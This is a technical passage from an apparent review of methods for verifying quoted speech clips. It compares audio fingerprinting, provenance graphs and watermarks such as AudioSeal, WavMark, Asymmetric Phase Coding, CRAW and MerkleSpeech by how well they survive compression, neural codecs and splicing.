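Both methods need somebody to find the right recording first. Recent tests suggest that this is harder for speech than for music, although Shan and Tsai had considered it "solved for all practical purposes" because services such as Shazam can identify a song from a few seconds of sound. Altwlkany, Selmanovic and colleagues (2026) tested three search methods on almost 45,000 recordings of 110 English speakers in *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech*. When background noise was 20 decibels below the speech, the best method matched 88.4% of fingerprints correctly, compared with 99.9% in an earlier test on music. When the noise was only 5 decibels below, it matched 59.9%, compared with 98.3% for music. With simulated echo, the best method matched 77% and an older method similar to Shazam's matched 28%. MP3 compression reduced accuracy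 much less.

These figures count individual fingerprints, and a ten-second clip contains dozens of them. A search can succeed even if two in five fingerprints match the wrong recording, as long as the errors don't all point to the same one. But the errors are not entirely random. When one neural method failed on speech whose pitch had changed, 30% of its wrong matches came from the right speaker, and none contained the right words. This could be a serious problem in an archive of one politician's speeches, where every wrong recording has the right speaker. Politicians also repeat favourite lines, and Altwlkany and colleagues advise using longer clips when an archive contains the same person repeating the same phrases.

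The archive may also lack the original. In *Audio Provenance Analysis in Heterogeneous Media Sets*, Gerhardt, Cuccovillo and Aichroth (2024) call a reverse audio search of the whole internet impractical, so their software compares only files that the user supplies. Journalists and other media professionals tested part of this software for vera.ai, a European research project on verification (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation report*). They liked the coloured display of matching passages, but thought that collecting possible sources was a heavy burden and cancelled out much of the time saved.

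The software was much more useful once somebody had found the original. In 2023 an account on X posted a video of Joe Biden, trimmed to make him seem senile. The news agency AFP found the original on the White House's YouTube channel by searching for still images from the video. Comparing the two by hand took a couple of hours, but Teyssou and colleagues report that the software found the matching passages within seconds. Its output showed only what the recordings had in common, so the user still needed an audio editor to show which words were missing. A display of each passage's position in the original, with the gaps marked, would have shown this directly.

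If a search finds nothing, a verifier can still use software that looks for splices without an original.

Someone who has found the source can also check what a post claims about a clip. In *Detecting Audio-Text Decontextualization through Entailment and Semantic Analysis*, Gerhardt, Cuccovillo and Aichroth (2026) tested programs that compare a recording with the text attached to it. They found that many of the manipulations in their test collection were undetectable from the audio and text alone. On the rest, their best programs were right in 92% of cases where the audio had been swapped and in 73% of cases where a name or similar detail in the text was false.

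### Clips from several places

An edit like *Panorama*'s, which joined quotes from 54 minutes apart, is difficult for both alignment methods. Lei and colleagues first find the region of the original that best matches the clip, then align the clip with that region and a short buffer on either side. The last quote lies far outside the buffer, so the software would label Trump's own words as an insertion. It would correctly detect that the clip was edited, but it couldn't locate the last quote in the original.

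Shan and Tsai's path can use the whole speech, but every skipped frame adds a penalty. At 100 frames a second, 54 minutes is 324,000 frames, so the penalty for skipping them is 324,000 when *γ* is 1. A four-second quote has only 400 frames, so matching it would lower the total only if each matched frame reduced the total by more than 810 compared with skipping the quote. Since *α* is twice the usual distance between matching frames, the reduction per frame is about as large as that distance, which should be small. The path with the lowest total would probably skip the quote. The path also can't move backwards, so it could not follow the reversed order of the first two quotes.

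A better approach is to search for each stretch of the clip separately. Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, did this with music. Their test clips consisted of one or more 10-second excerpts, which could come from different tracks, with distortions and fades between them. The software finds the closest fingerprints for each short segment, groups them by track, and fits a line to the times:

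time in original = *a* × time in clip + *b*

If the clip plays at its original speed, *a* is 1 and *b* is the difference between source position and clip time. With 99 tracks in the archive, the best model scored 95.5% for identifying the tracks and 86.4% for locating the excerpts. Both are F1 scores, which fall when the software misses a match or reports a wrong one. With 953 tracks, the scores dropped to 87.3% and 74.7%. The software also keeps only the strongest line for each track, so if a clip joined two parts of the same speech, it would report one part and miss the other. A verifier for edited speeches would have to keep every line with enough matches.

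The software of Gerhardt and colleagues can return any number of matches between two files, with each match's length and its start time in both files, which is the information needed for a verification map. It works for stretches as short as three seconds. That would cover a typical quote in the *Panorama* clip, which fitted three quotes into 12 seconds, but "and I'll be there with you" probably takes less than three seconds. A verifier might find such a short phrase by searching the original recording again, just before and after the passage that matches the neighboring quote.

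Gerhardt and colleagues also use the matches to build a provenance graph, which shows how the files in a collection are related. If two files match over almost their whole length, the software treats them as copies of the same recording and arranges the copies in a tree, with the least altered version at the root. If two files share only a passage, it draws an arrow from the tree that supplied the passage to the recording that reused it.

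The graphs were tested on compilations containing four-second excerpts. When the excerpts of speech came from a single source and the joins were simple, the software found every link between a compilation and its sources. It found only 44% of the links when the compilations combined two recordings of the same speaker and used cross-fades and background noise to hide the joins. It correctly identified which copy an editor had used for about half of the links in the simple compilations and at most a tenth in the difficult ones. Confusing two copies matters little to a verifier if both contain the same words. A missed link is worse because it leaves a genuine quote unverified.

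### Other microphones and added music

Shan and Tsai's proposal relies on several news agencies recording the same speech. But in their tests, and in those of Lei and colleagues, every clip came from the same recording as the original, so the microphone and its position never changed. Neither set of tests covered a genuine recording made separately, such as one filmed from the back of the hall.

Two such recordings can be synchronised. *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026) contains talks recorded by both a webcam and a separate room microphone. After correction for the delay between them, the two recordings were within 50 milliseconds of each other in all 48 sessions that had both. *Automatic Organisation, Segmentation, and Filtering of User-Generated Audio Content* (Mordido, Magalhães and Cavaco, 2017) uses audio fingerprints to group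 and synchronise different people's recordings of the same concerts, and a trained filter to detect wrong matches.

Deciding whether the words match is harder. A microphone that makes everything sound brighter shifts the features by roughly the same amount in every frame, and Lei and colleagues' test removes this shift by subtracting the average difference. Echo and audience noise vary between frames, which increases *σ*, so a replaced word stands out less. The dataset they used also includes versions recorded in other acoustic conditions, but they left those for future work.

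Music that an editor adds only to the clip causes similar trouble, because it alters every frame beneath it and may leave genuine speech unverified. Two of Shan and Tsai's Trump recordings had 20 seconds of background music, but it was in both the original and the clips, so it could even have helped the software match them. A forger could use added music to hide a replaced word, which without the music might show up as one short unverified stretch in an otherwise verified clip. With music over everything, the whole clip could become unverified, and the map would no longer show where to listen.

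## How AudioSeal locates a watermark in time

If the issuer has watermarked the original, a verifier can check a clip with only a detector, without searching an archive for the original. AudioSeal, a watermark that researchers mostly from Meta published in 2024, has a detector that produces a separate result for every sample of the recording, or 16,000 results per second at its sampling rate.

### The generator and the detector

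In *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained two neural networks together. The generator takes a recording *s* and produces a faint waveform *δ* of the same length, and the marked recording is *s* + *δ*. The detector takes any recording and computes the probability that each sample carries the mark. Software labels a sample as marked if this probability exceeds 0.5, and the labels form a presence map.

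Each training example is one second long. After the generator marks it, the training program picks five random points and alters or keeps the tenth of a second that follows each one. It restores the unmarked original with a probability of 40%, and it inserts silence, inserts a piece of another recording, or leaves the mark in place with a probability of 20% each. Silence and pieces of other recordings imitate real edits. When the original is restored, the voice, words and room stay the same, so the detector has to rely on the mark alone. The program then adds noise or an echo, filters the sound, compresses it or changes its speed, and it more often picks the changes that the detector currently handles worst.

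Since the program made the cuts itself, it knows which samples still carry the mark. The localisation loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, compares this knowledge with the detector's output:

loss = −(1/*T*) Σ [ *y* ln *D* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *D*) ]

Here *T* is the number of samples, *y* is 1 for a marked sample and 0 for an unmarked one, and *D* is the detector's probability that the sample is marked. A marked sample adds about 0.11 to the sum if *D* is 0.9, and about 2.3 if *D* is 0.1. Because the sum runs over individual samples, a detector that finds the mark but places its edge 10 milliseconds too late is still penalized for 160 wrong samples.

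Other parts of the loss keep the mark quiet. People rarely notice a faint sound that coincides with a louder one at similar frequencies, so training pushes the mark into the places where the speech is loud. In a listening test, people rated the marked speech 77 out of 100 on average and the unmarked originals 80.

AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 different values. The generator mixes the message into its calculations at every moment, and the detector outputs 16 more values per sample, one for each bit. To read the message, software averages each bit over all the samples that the detector has labeled as marked, then picks the known message that differs from the result in the fewest bits. The message is harder to recover from altered audio than the mark is to detect. San Roman and colleagues tried to tell 10,000 possible messages apart in five-second clips that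 they had filtered, compressed or otherwise altered. On average, they identified the right message in 56% of the clips and assigned the wrong message to 12% of the clips in which they detected a mark.

### WavMark's sliding window

The main alternative to AudioSeal at the time was WavMark, from Microsoft Research Asia and Renmin University. *WavMark* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) hides 32 bits in one second of sound and repeats them in every following second. Some of the bits form a fixed pattern, and the rest are the payload. The start of each second is unknown, so the decoder reads a one-second window, checks for the pattern, then moves the window forward by 0.05 seconds and repeats. Training included windows misaligned by up to 0.1 seconds, so 0.05-second steps shouldn't skip a mark.

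WavMark's search makes 20 attempts per second of audio and is slowest on unmarked recordings, where every attempt fails. On unmarked clips of up to ten seconds, San Roman and colleagues measured an average of 1.7 seconds for WavMark and 3 milliseconds for AudioSeal. AudioSeal is faster because its detector needs only one pass.

The search can also find marks that aren't there. The released version of WavMark uses 16 pattern bits. San Roman and colleagues found that its outputs on unmarked speech are biased towards 0, so the rate of false alarms depends on which bits the issuer chose. It can be much higher than the theoretical rate of one window in 65,536, or about once every 55 minutes, which assumes that the bits decoded from unmarked sound are like fair coin tosses.

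San Roman and colleagues compared how well AudioSeal and WavMark locate a watermark by marking a randomly placed stretch in each of a set of ten-second clips. They scored the results by intersection over union (IoU), the time covered by both the predicted and the true region divided by the time covered by either. When one second in ten was marked, AudioSeal scored 0.99 and WavMark 0.35. If a detector finds the whole marked second but labels too much around it, 0.99 corresponds to 10 milliseconds of excess and 0.35 to almost two seconds. The paper's appendix gives AudioSeal only 0.80 on this task, which would be a quarter of a second of excess, about the length of the word "not".

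The difference between the two systems was large in either case, but the comparison dates from early 2024, and WavMark's designers built it to carry messages rather than locate boundaries. The test also placed a short marked stretch in unmarked speech, whereas someone verifying a quotation needs to find the reverse, a forged word that leaves a short unmarked stretch in marked speech. A detector that missed a quarter-second unmarked stretch in a ten-second clip would still have an IoU of 0.975. AudioSeal's training did include unmarked stretches of a tenth of a second, which is a reason to expect it to find them.

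### From marking fakes to marking originals

San Roman and colleagues designed AudioSeal for companies that offer synthetic voices. Such a company marks everything its software generates, so a mark in part of a clip means that a machine made that part. An issuer who wants to prove where a quotation came from would instead use AudioSeal to mark the genuine recording. The same detector output would then mean that the marked part came from that recording.

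| Detector's output | If the issuer marks machine-made speech | If the issuer marks the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mark present | A machine made this stretch | This stretch comes from the issuer's recording |
| Mark absent | The speech may be genuine, or come from a generator that adds no mark | The stretch may be an insertion, or genuine sound that has lost its mark |
| Mark missed by mistake | A fake goes unnoticed | Genuine words remain unverified |
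| Mark reported by mistake | Genuine speech looks fake | Foreign words look verified |

A verifier can learn more from a missing mark when the mark is meant for genuine recordings, provided the verifier knows how the clip has been processed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this argument for their own mark in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking*. They measured which kinds of processing the mark survives, and they regard its absence as informative after those kinds. After harsher processing, the mark could be missing because it was damaged.

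Marking genuine speech instead of synthetic speech also changes the incentives for forgery. Hardly anyone gains by making their own genuine speech look synthetic, except perhaps to swamp a detection system with false alarms, but a forger would gain from putting a trusted broadcaster's mark on a fake. AudioSeal offers little protection against this because its generator is public. Yang and colleagues used it to produce valid marks in all 30 of their attempts. An issuer could train a private generator, but San Roman and colleagues advise keeping the detector secret too, because they found that someone who has it can remove the mark with little loss of sound quality. A secret detector suits a company that checks uploads on its own servers, but it is less suitable for provenance, because people who doubt a clip would have to send it to the issuer, or to a service the issuer trusts, and believe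 the answer.

### What a presence map leaves out

If Trump's whole speech had been watermarked with AudioSeal, the presence map of the *Panorama* clip would have shown the watermark throughout, perhaps with brief interruptions at the two splices. The map would have looked the same if the last quote had come from a different watermarked speech.

The map doesn't show which recording a passage came from or where in that recording it was. The 16-bit message could carry this information if it changed from chunk to chunk, but AudioSeal's standard decoder can't read a changing message because it averages each bit over the whole clip. Sixteen bits are enough to number the two-second chunks of a 36-hour recording. Ono's MerkleSpeech similarly gives each two-second chunk its own identifier.

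Suppose that half of a clip carries the message 1011 and the other half carries 1101. Averaged over the clip, the four bits are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The first and last bits are correct for both halves, but the other two depend on noise, so the decoder may output 1001 or 1111, which nobody embedded. If the first message fills two-thirds of the clip, the decoder outputs 1011 and the result omits the second recording.

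Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Time to Collapse* that other released decoders also merge their evidence. WavMark's decoder averages the payloads from all the windows where it found the pattern. The decoder they built for AURA, a newer watermark, takes a majority vote. All of them return one payload per clip.

Wang and colleagues tried to recover two messages without changing the watermarks. They divided eight-second clips into two-second slots and embedded message A in the first and third slots and message B in the second and fourth. They then trained a small neural network to recover both messages from the sequence of detector outputs. For comparison, they applied the old fixed rules using the same information about which slot belonged to which message. The table shows how often, in per cent, each method recovered both messages with no wrong bits after one or three distortions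 such as noise or filtering.

| Watermark | One distortion, fixed rule | One distortion, trained network | Three distortions, fixed rule | Three distortions, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavMark | 73.7 | 81.9 | 31.4 | 45.6 |
| AURA | 67.4 | 77.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 |
| AudioSeal | 0.1 | 16.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 |

AudioSeal was the best at locating its own watermark in 2024, but it is by far the worst here at keeping two identities apart. Averaging is only part of the reason. Even on undistorted clips, its detector recovered message A correctly in 98.7% of cases and message B in 0.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the detector loses the second message before any averaging, because its output at each moment depends on the surrounding sound. WavMark reads each second separately, so its fixed rule recovered both messages from nearly every undistorted clip.

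The test did not run AudioSeal's detector on each slot separately. A verifier could cut the clip into pieces and run the detector on each one, which might work better for quotes lasting several seconds.

All these results assume that the decoder is given the exact sample where each slot begins. Wang and colleagues did not test clips with a missing beginning, and they left speed changes out of the two-message tests because these would shift the slots. But a quotation almost always lacks the beginning of the recording, and a splice in the middle shifts every slot after it. The network outputs only the two messages. Their positions come from the known slots, so an edited clip, whose slots are unknown, would need a further method to produce a verification map.

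### Reading a message from a clip that starts anywhere

AudioSeal can detect its watermark wherever a clip starts, because the detector scores each sample using the surrounding audio. A decoder that reads a message in blocks has to locate where the blocks begin, which WavMark does by trying many windows.

*SyncGuard* (Gan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by putting the entire message into every frame of the sound. Its network turns a 32-bit message into a pattern the size of one frame and copies it into all the frames, about 86 of which start every second. The decoder analyses the frames, averages the results over time and reads the bits, so it doesn't matter which frames are left. Gan and colleagues removed up to 85% of each recording, from the beginning, middle or end, and still recovered every bit. When they removed only 20%, the best older method they tested got 79% of the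 bits right, compared with 50% for guessing.

This robustness makes partial verification harder. Because every frame carries the same message, an editor can delete or reorder sentences without changing what the decoder reads. The mark's boundaries are also imprecise. In another test, Gan and colleagues hid a one-second mark in a three-second recording and moved the decoder across it in small steps. The decoder still read the message correctly when it was half a second away from the true position. This tolerance makes the mark easy to find but leaves about half a second of uncertainty at each edge.

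A watermark that gives positions in the original recording has to change over time, so the decoder has to identify which part it is reading. Yang and colleagues deal with this in Asymmetric Phase Coding, which needs no neural network. It hides a 49-character text message and a complete digital signature. With error correction, these take up 1,160 bits, about 72 times as many as AudioSeal's message. The issuer can't sign a recording shorter than 4.09 seconds.

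The software writes the bits twice, using a different method each time. The first method sets the phase of certain frequencies (the point in its cycle where each wave starts) to one of two values. The second compares the strengths of two neighbouring frequencies and adjusts the difference to be close to an even number for a 0 or an odd number for a 1. If the difference is 2.3 and the bit is 1, the software changes the difference to 3. Compression may later reduce it to 2.8, but the decoder still rounds this to 3 and reads a 1.

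The decoder must divide the sound into the same 2,048-sample frames as the signer. If a clip starts in the middle of a frame, each of the decoder's frames will contain parts of two of the signer's, and the bits will be wrong. The optional offset search tries other starting samples and skips different numbers of frames until it finds a valid signature. A wrong starting point doesn't produce a valid signature, so the decoder can safely make a huge number of attempts. On 1,000 unsigned clips, it made about 45 million attempts without accepting a signature. In the same number of attempts, random bits would match WavMark's 16-bit pattern nearly 700 times.

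The search recovered the signature after all 26 of the shifts that Yang and colleagues tested, in at least 97.6% of clips each time. These shifts delayed the sound. When they instead cut 44 samples from the beginning, about a thousandth of a second, 85.9% of the clips verified. They also replaced parts of ten-second clips with silence, which leaves the remaining sound in its place:

- With the first 5% silent, 99.2% of clips verified, and with the first 40% silent, 92.3%.
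- With the last 84% silent, 97.2% verified. One copy of the signed message lies in the first 2.23 seconds, and the error correction makes up for the end of that copy, which the silence wipes out.

These figures are encouraging for quotations that start near the beginning of a signed block. A quotation from the middle of a block is missing the block's entire beginning, which is a harder case than a silent beginning or a cut of 44 samples.

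If a signature survives when 84% of the sound is silence, as in the last result, it would presumably survive if that 84% were somebody else's speech. Yang and colleagues say that in the standard mode, a valid signature proves who signed the hidden message and that nobody has changed the message, but not that the surrounding audio is authentic. An optional mode also signs a description of the sound. It rejected every attempt to move a signed message into a different recording, including 195 that used the most similar recording in a collection of 5,607 clips. This doesn't show that the mode would catch the replacement of a single word such as "not", because swapping a whole recording is a much bigger change.

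The signed message can hold a recording's name and a time within that recording. If an issuer put a different time into each block, a verifier could learn, at intervals of several seconds, which recording the speech came from and where in that recording it occurred. Yang and colleagues used the same message in every clip of their main test, so nobody yet knows how well this would work on a spliced quotation.

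### What compression does to the marks

Ordinary compression is a fairly small problem. San Roman and colleagues detected AudioSeal's watermark perfectly after MP3 and AAC compression. The signature in Asymmetric Phase Coding verified in 99.7% of clips after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, and in 98.3% after compression in Ogg Vorbis, a similar format. The message carried by AudioSeal's watermark survives less reliably. In *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) recovered all its bits after MP3 but only 73% of them after AAC.

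Neural codecs damage the watermark far more than MP3 does. A neural codec turns speech into a short sequence of codes, and a second network builds a new waveform from them. MP3 is designed to stay close to the original waveform, while a neural codec only has to produce speech that sounds the same. The codes have no room for details that listeners don't notice, such as a good watermark.

In *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026) tested whether watermarks survive compression by Mimi, the codec of the spoken dialogue system Moshi. They set each detector to raise false alarms on at most 1% of unmarked recordings. AudioSeal's detector found nearly every mark before compression, but only 0.2% of them after one pass through Mimi.

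After eight passes the detection rate was back up to 22.5%, but the mark had not returned. Each pass raises AudioSeal's score for all audio, marked or not, and after eight passes the detector also flagged 10.5% of unmarked recordings. With another codec, EnCodec, the detection rate after eight passes was 82.3% and the false alarm rate was 75.3%. False alarms are a nuisance for someone looking for synthetic speech, but they are worse for someone who uses the mark to recognise an original, because three-quarters of unmarked recordings would look verified after eight EnCodec passes. A verifier therefore needs to know the false alarm rate on audio that has been through the same processing as the clip.

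In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) compared several watermarks on 2,620 recordings. One was their own, which they trained to survive neural codecs. They used the share of correct message bits to decide whether a mark was present. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 means the software found every mark without a false alarm and 0 means it found none.

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | CRAW |
|---|---|---|---|
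| MP3 at 8 kilobits per second | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| EnCodec | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| FACodec | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| TiCodec | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Heavy noise, then a neural noise remover | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

AudioSeal's low score after EnCodec seems to contradict San Roman and colleagues, who reported 98% accuracy with the same codec. Part of the explanation may be that they measured whether the watermark could be detected, while Chernin and Fetaya measured whether its message could be read correctly. Li and colleagues also tested the message after EnCodec and found only 50% of its bits correct, which is no better than guessing. The codec's settings may have differed too.

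The last row matters for everyday use because call and online meeting software often removes noise automatically. A journalist who records a marked broadcast in a noisy room and cleans up the sound could accidentally erase the mark.

### Marks that survive neural codecs

CRAW's mark survives mainly because its training included a neural codec. By itself, this made the mark much more audible and lowered a standard quality score, on which about 4.5 is the best possible result, from 4.0 to 3.1. Chernin and Fetaya brought the score back to 4.0, chiefly by letting the decoder concentrate on the most useful frames and by removing the mark from the parts of the sound where it hurt the score most. Like the older decoders, CRAW's combines the whole clip into a single message, in this case of only ten bits, so it doesn't map where the mark is present. Lee and colleagues could no longer detect the mark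 after four passes through Mimi.

Li and colleagues use a louder mark that resembles speech. A codec generates a version of the recording that carries the message, and another network blends it into the original, mostly where someone is speaking. 99% of the bits were correct after the recording passed through EnCodec, and 93% after FACodec, which was not used in training. Twenty listeners could hardly tell marked from unmarked recordings. But an issuer would have to mix machine-generated sound into the recording meant to serve as the original, and a broadcaster or a court might object to that even if nobody can hear it.

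Other designs place the mark inside the codec's representation of speech, so that the codec is more likely to preserve it. *NeuMark* (2026) spreads a 16-bit message over several layers of a codec's codes. The mark in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) fades more gradually than AudioSeal's or WavMark's when audio passes repeatedly through EnCodec, and it also survives a second codec not used in its training.

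Lee and colleagues' own watermark, Redwing, is the most durable under Mimi. Their detector still found it in 80.7% of recordings after eight passes. However, Redwing works by influencing which codes a speech generator chooses, so it can't mark speech recorded with a microphone. Cropping also removes most of the watermark, so it would work poorly for quotations anyway.

A mark that survives one codec may not survive another. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) compares marks trained with different codecs. Training with Mimi or with SNAC, another recent codec, helped against many codecs not included in the training, but training with one of these two did not protect a mark against the other. Training with a modern codec probably protects a mark against older and weaker codecs. But an issuer needs protection against newer ones, because people may still be quoting a recording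 published today when platforms have switched to codecs that don't exist yet.

Where the mark is weak or missing can help a verifier work out why. A codec processes the whole file, so it should weaken the mark more or less everywhere. If the mark is strong throughout a sentence except for a quarter of a second in the middle, an edit is the more likely cause. Neural speech editors make this harder to judge because they may also erase the mark from words that nobody changed. If they do, the verifier finds no mark anywhere in the clip, just as it would in an unedited clip that has passed through a neural codec.

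## How MerkleSpeech signs each two seconds of speech

MerkleSpeech, which Ono published in February 2026, hides a different message in every two-second chunk of a recording. A verifier who can read a single chunk can identify the recording and the chunk's position in it, and can't learn either from AudioSeal's mark. MerkleSpeech also links each chunk to a digital signature, and the verifier doesn't need a copy of the original.

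### Signing the recording

The issuer divides the recording into two-second chunks that don't overlap. At 16,000 samples per second, each chunk has 32,000 samples. Every chunk gets a 32-byte payload with five fields:

- the version of the format
- a random content identifier, which is the same throughout the recording
- the chunk index, which starts at 0 and rises by one with each chunk
- a shortened copy of the Merkle tree's root
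- an identifier for the issuer's key

Error correction adds eight bytes, which let the decoder repair up to four wrong bytes. The software therefore has to hide 40 bytes (320 bits) in two seconds of speech, or 160 bits per second. WavMark hides 32 bits per second, and AudioSeal's whole message is 16 bits. *KeyBound* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested different message lengths in a watermark for one-second clips. In unaltered speech, it recovered 16-bit messages perfectly, but only 72% of the bits were correct in 32-bit messages and 64% in 64-bit messages. Its watermark was trained to survive neural codecs, which leaves less room for a long message. The closest comparison is Asymmetric Phase Coding, which hides 116 bits per second.

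To hide the bits, MerkleSpeech measures the strength of each frequency in short overlapping frames, then rounds selected strengths in the 300 to 3,400 hertz band to steps that stand for 0 or 1. It writes each bit in up to 16 places selected by a secret key, for a total of up to 5,120 places per chunk, about a fifth of the measurements in that band. Because the frames overlap, changing one measurement disturbs its neighbours, so the software repeats the rounding until it can read every bit, usually after four or five passes.

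The issuer then computes a 256-bit fingerprint of each marked chunk. The software describes the chunk with 13 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, the same kind of description that cross-verification uses, and multiplies them by a fixed table of random numbers. Each bit of the fingerprint records whether one of the results is positive:

*f*ₖ = 1 if *r*ₖ · *m* > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here *m* is the list of coefficients and *r*ₖ is row *k* of the table. SHA-256 turns the fingerprint into a leaf of the Merkle tree. The issuer signs the tree's root and publishes a manifest containing the root, the signature and the settings a verifier needs to repeat the calculation.

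The fingerprint has to come from the marked audio because that is the version people will hear. The mark can change a fingerprint considerably. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) found in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that watermarking changed 62% of images so much that a standard fingerprint no longer matched.

With this order, the mark can't practically contain part of the root, because the root depends on fingerprints of the marked audio. The issuer could leave that field out of the mark, since the content identifier already leads to the signed root.

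### Checking a clip

For each two-second window of a clip, the verifier's software takes five steps:

1. It reads the watermark and corrects errors in the payload.
2. It uses the content identifier to fetch the manifest from an online repository.
3. It checks the issuer's signature on the manifest.
4. It computes the fingerprint of the window and hashes it into a leaf.
5. It fetches the inclusion proof for the chunk index and checks that the leaf belongs to the signed tree.

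The lenient check, which Ono calls "WM-only", requires the first three steps, and the strict check requires all five. The map shows a reason for each failed window, but every reason can have a harmless or a suspicious cause.

| Reason for the failure | Harmless explanation | Suspicious explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable watermark | Noise, echo or a reporter's voice | Someone inserted speech |
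| Missing manifest | The repository is offline | Someone invented the identifier |
| Invalid signature | The manifest has a damaged entry | Someone forged the manifest |
| Missing proof | The repository has lost a record | Someone invented the chunk index |
| Leaf not in the tree | Someone resampled the clip | Someone replaced a word |

The repository's operator can't forge a recording's manifest without the issuer's signing key, but can withhold the manifest. Genuine speech would then go unverified, so Ono recommends that verifiers keep local copies of manifests. The leaves for a half-hour speech fill about 29 kilobytes, less than two seconds of MP3 audio at 128 kilobits per second. A verifier who downloads all the leaves can rebuild the tree without requesting individual proofs, so the operator can't tell which sentence the verifier is checking.

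### Results on unaltered and unmarked speech

Ono tested the system on LibriSpeech, a public collection of English audiobook recordings. Of 695 unaltered marked chunks, 694 passed both checks.

Ono also drew 1.5 million two-second windows at random from unmarked recordings, and none passed either check. This test is weaker than it looks, because the windows came from about five hours of speech and covered each moment about 170 times on average. Ono warns that the overlapping windows are not independent. Kazempourradi and colleagues avoid this problem in their own tests by counting source recordings instead of the samples taken from them. Counted that way, Ono found no false positives in about 2,420 recordings, which rules out only a false-positive rate above about 0.15% of such recordings.

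The design is a better reason to expect few false positives. If the decoder reads random bits from unmarked speech, error correction will turn about one window in 48,000 into a valid payload, or about 30 of the 1.5 million windows, because it accepts anything within four bytes of a valid payload. But a random content identifier would almost never lead to an existing manifest, so the lenient check would still reject those windows.

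A system without this lookup can produce many false alarms. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested four versions of TrustMark, an image watermark whose detector reports a mark whenever error correction succeeds. The detector reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version.

### Results after processing

The table shows the percentage of chunks that passed each check after a change to the sound. Ono used 90 chunks for each row.

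| Change to the sound | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Mild clipping of the loudest peaks | 100 | 100 |
| Resampling to 12 kHz and back | 100 | 0 |
| Resampling to 8 kHz and back | 100 | 0 |
| Noise 30 dB below the speech | 100 | 0 |
| Filter that keeps the telephone band | 86 | 0 |
| Noise 20 dB below the speech | 61 | 0 |
| Noise 10 dB below the speech | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate echo | 0 | 0 |

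The 61% is a rough figure, since 52% of chunks passed in another run with the same settings but different payloads. This level of noise also disrupts other watermarks. When Zhu and colleagues added the same level of noise to one-second clips, they detected AudioSeal's watermark in 49% of them and WavMark's in fewer than 1%.

MerkleSpeech's mark is also stronger than those of AudioSeal and WavMark. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 15.1 decibels, so the speech has about 32 times the power of the mark. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured 27 decibels for AudioSeal and 36 for WavMark, or about 500 and 4,000 times the power.

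A strong watermark can be hard to hear because louder speech can cover it. Another watermark, Perth, had a power ratio of only 15.5 decibels but scored 4.38 on PESQ, a standard estimate of speech quality, almost as high as AudioSeal's 4.44. Ono measured only the power ratio, so how MerkleSpeech sounds to listeners is still unknown.

An issuer can make the mark quieter, but it then survives less noise. With noise 20 decibels below the speech, 94% of chunks passed the lenient check when the mark was 9.1 decibels below the speech, and none passed when it was about 27 decibels below.

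Ono didn't test MP3, AAC or any other compression, although almost every clip on a social media platform has been compressed. The mark may well survive compression, since Asymmetric Phase Coding also hides bits by rounding the strengths of frequencies, and its signatures survived MP3 in nearly all clips. Neural codecs are more likely to erase the mark, since they erased several of those that other researchers tested. Ono calls testing against neural codecs a clear next step.

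### Why the strict check can't find a forged word in a processed clip

To pass the strict check, a chunk must reproduce all 256 bits of its fingerprint. If processing flips each bit independently with a probability of 1%, a genuine chunk has only a 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, chance of passing. Even at 0.1%, almost a quarter of genuine chunks would fail.

The strict check is therefore useful only until somebody processes the clip. Suppose a forger replaces a quarter-second word in a 20-second clip. Nine chunks pass the strict check and one fails, so the map shows which chunk was changed. If a platform then resamples the clip, all ten chunks fail the strict check, and the map no longer distinguishes the forged chunk from the genuine ones. All ten may still pass the lenient check, because the replacement damages on average only about two of the 16 copies of each bit.

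An issuer could avoid some of this by publishing the fingerprints as well as their hashes, which would add only 32 bytes per chunk. The verifier would hash the published fingerprint and use the inclusion proof to confirm that the issuer signed it. The verifier would then count how many of its bits differ from the clip's fingerprint, and accept a small difference to allow for processing. The fingerprint would still need to change more when a word is replaced than when the audio is compressed.

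Other systems already separate the two comparisons in this way. In *Is this my president speaking?* (Shahid and Roy, 2023), a device next to a live speaker computes a description of the speech, signs it and displays it as a series of QR codes facing the audience. Anyone who films the speech records the codes along with the sound. A verifier's software reads the signed description from the picture and uses a neural network to compare it with the sound, allowing for echo and noise at the camera. This comparison was right in 94.4% of cases. Unlike MerkleSpeech, this system can protect recordings made by the audience, but an editor can defeat it by cropping the codes out of the picture or publishing only the sound.

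*BVI* (Pothapala, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar comparison for phone calls, but doesn't build on MerkleSpeech. Software at both ends computes short codes that should stay similar when the phone network changes the sound, and compares them during the call. When the call ends, the software records a commitment to the whole sequence of codes on a public ledger, so either party can later prove what they were.

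The optional mode of Asymmetric Phase Coding signs a description of the audio that tolerates small changes. It reduces a ten-second clip to 511 bits and accepts a difference of up to 12 bits. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the descriptions of unrelated clips differed by at least 192 bits, and 96.1% of genuine clips still verified after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second. A signed description can therefore tolerate some change, but replacing one word might also change no more than 12 bits and so go undetected.

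### Copied marks and the secret key

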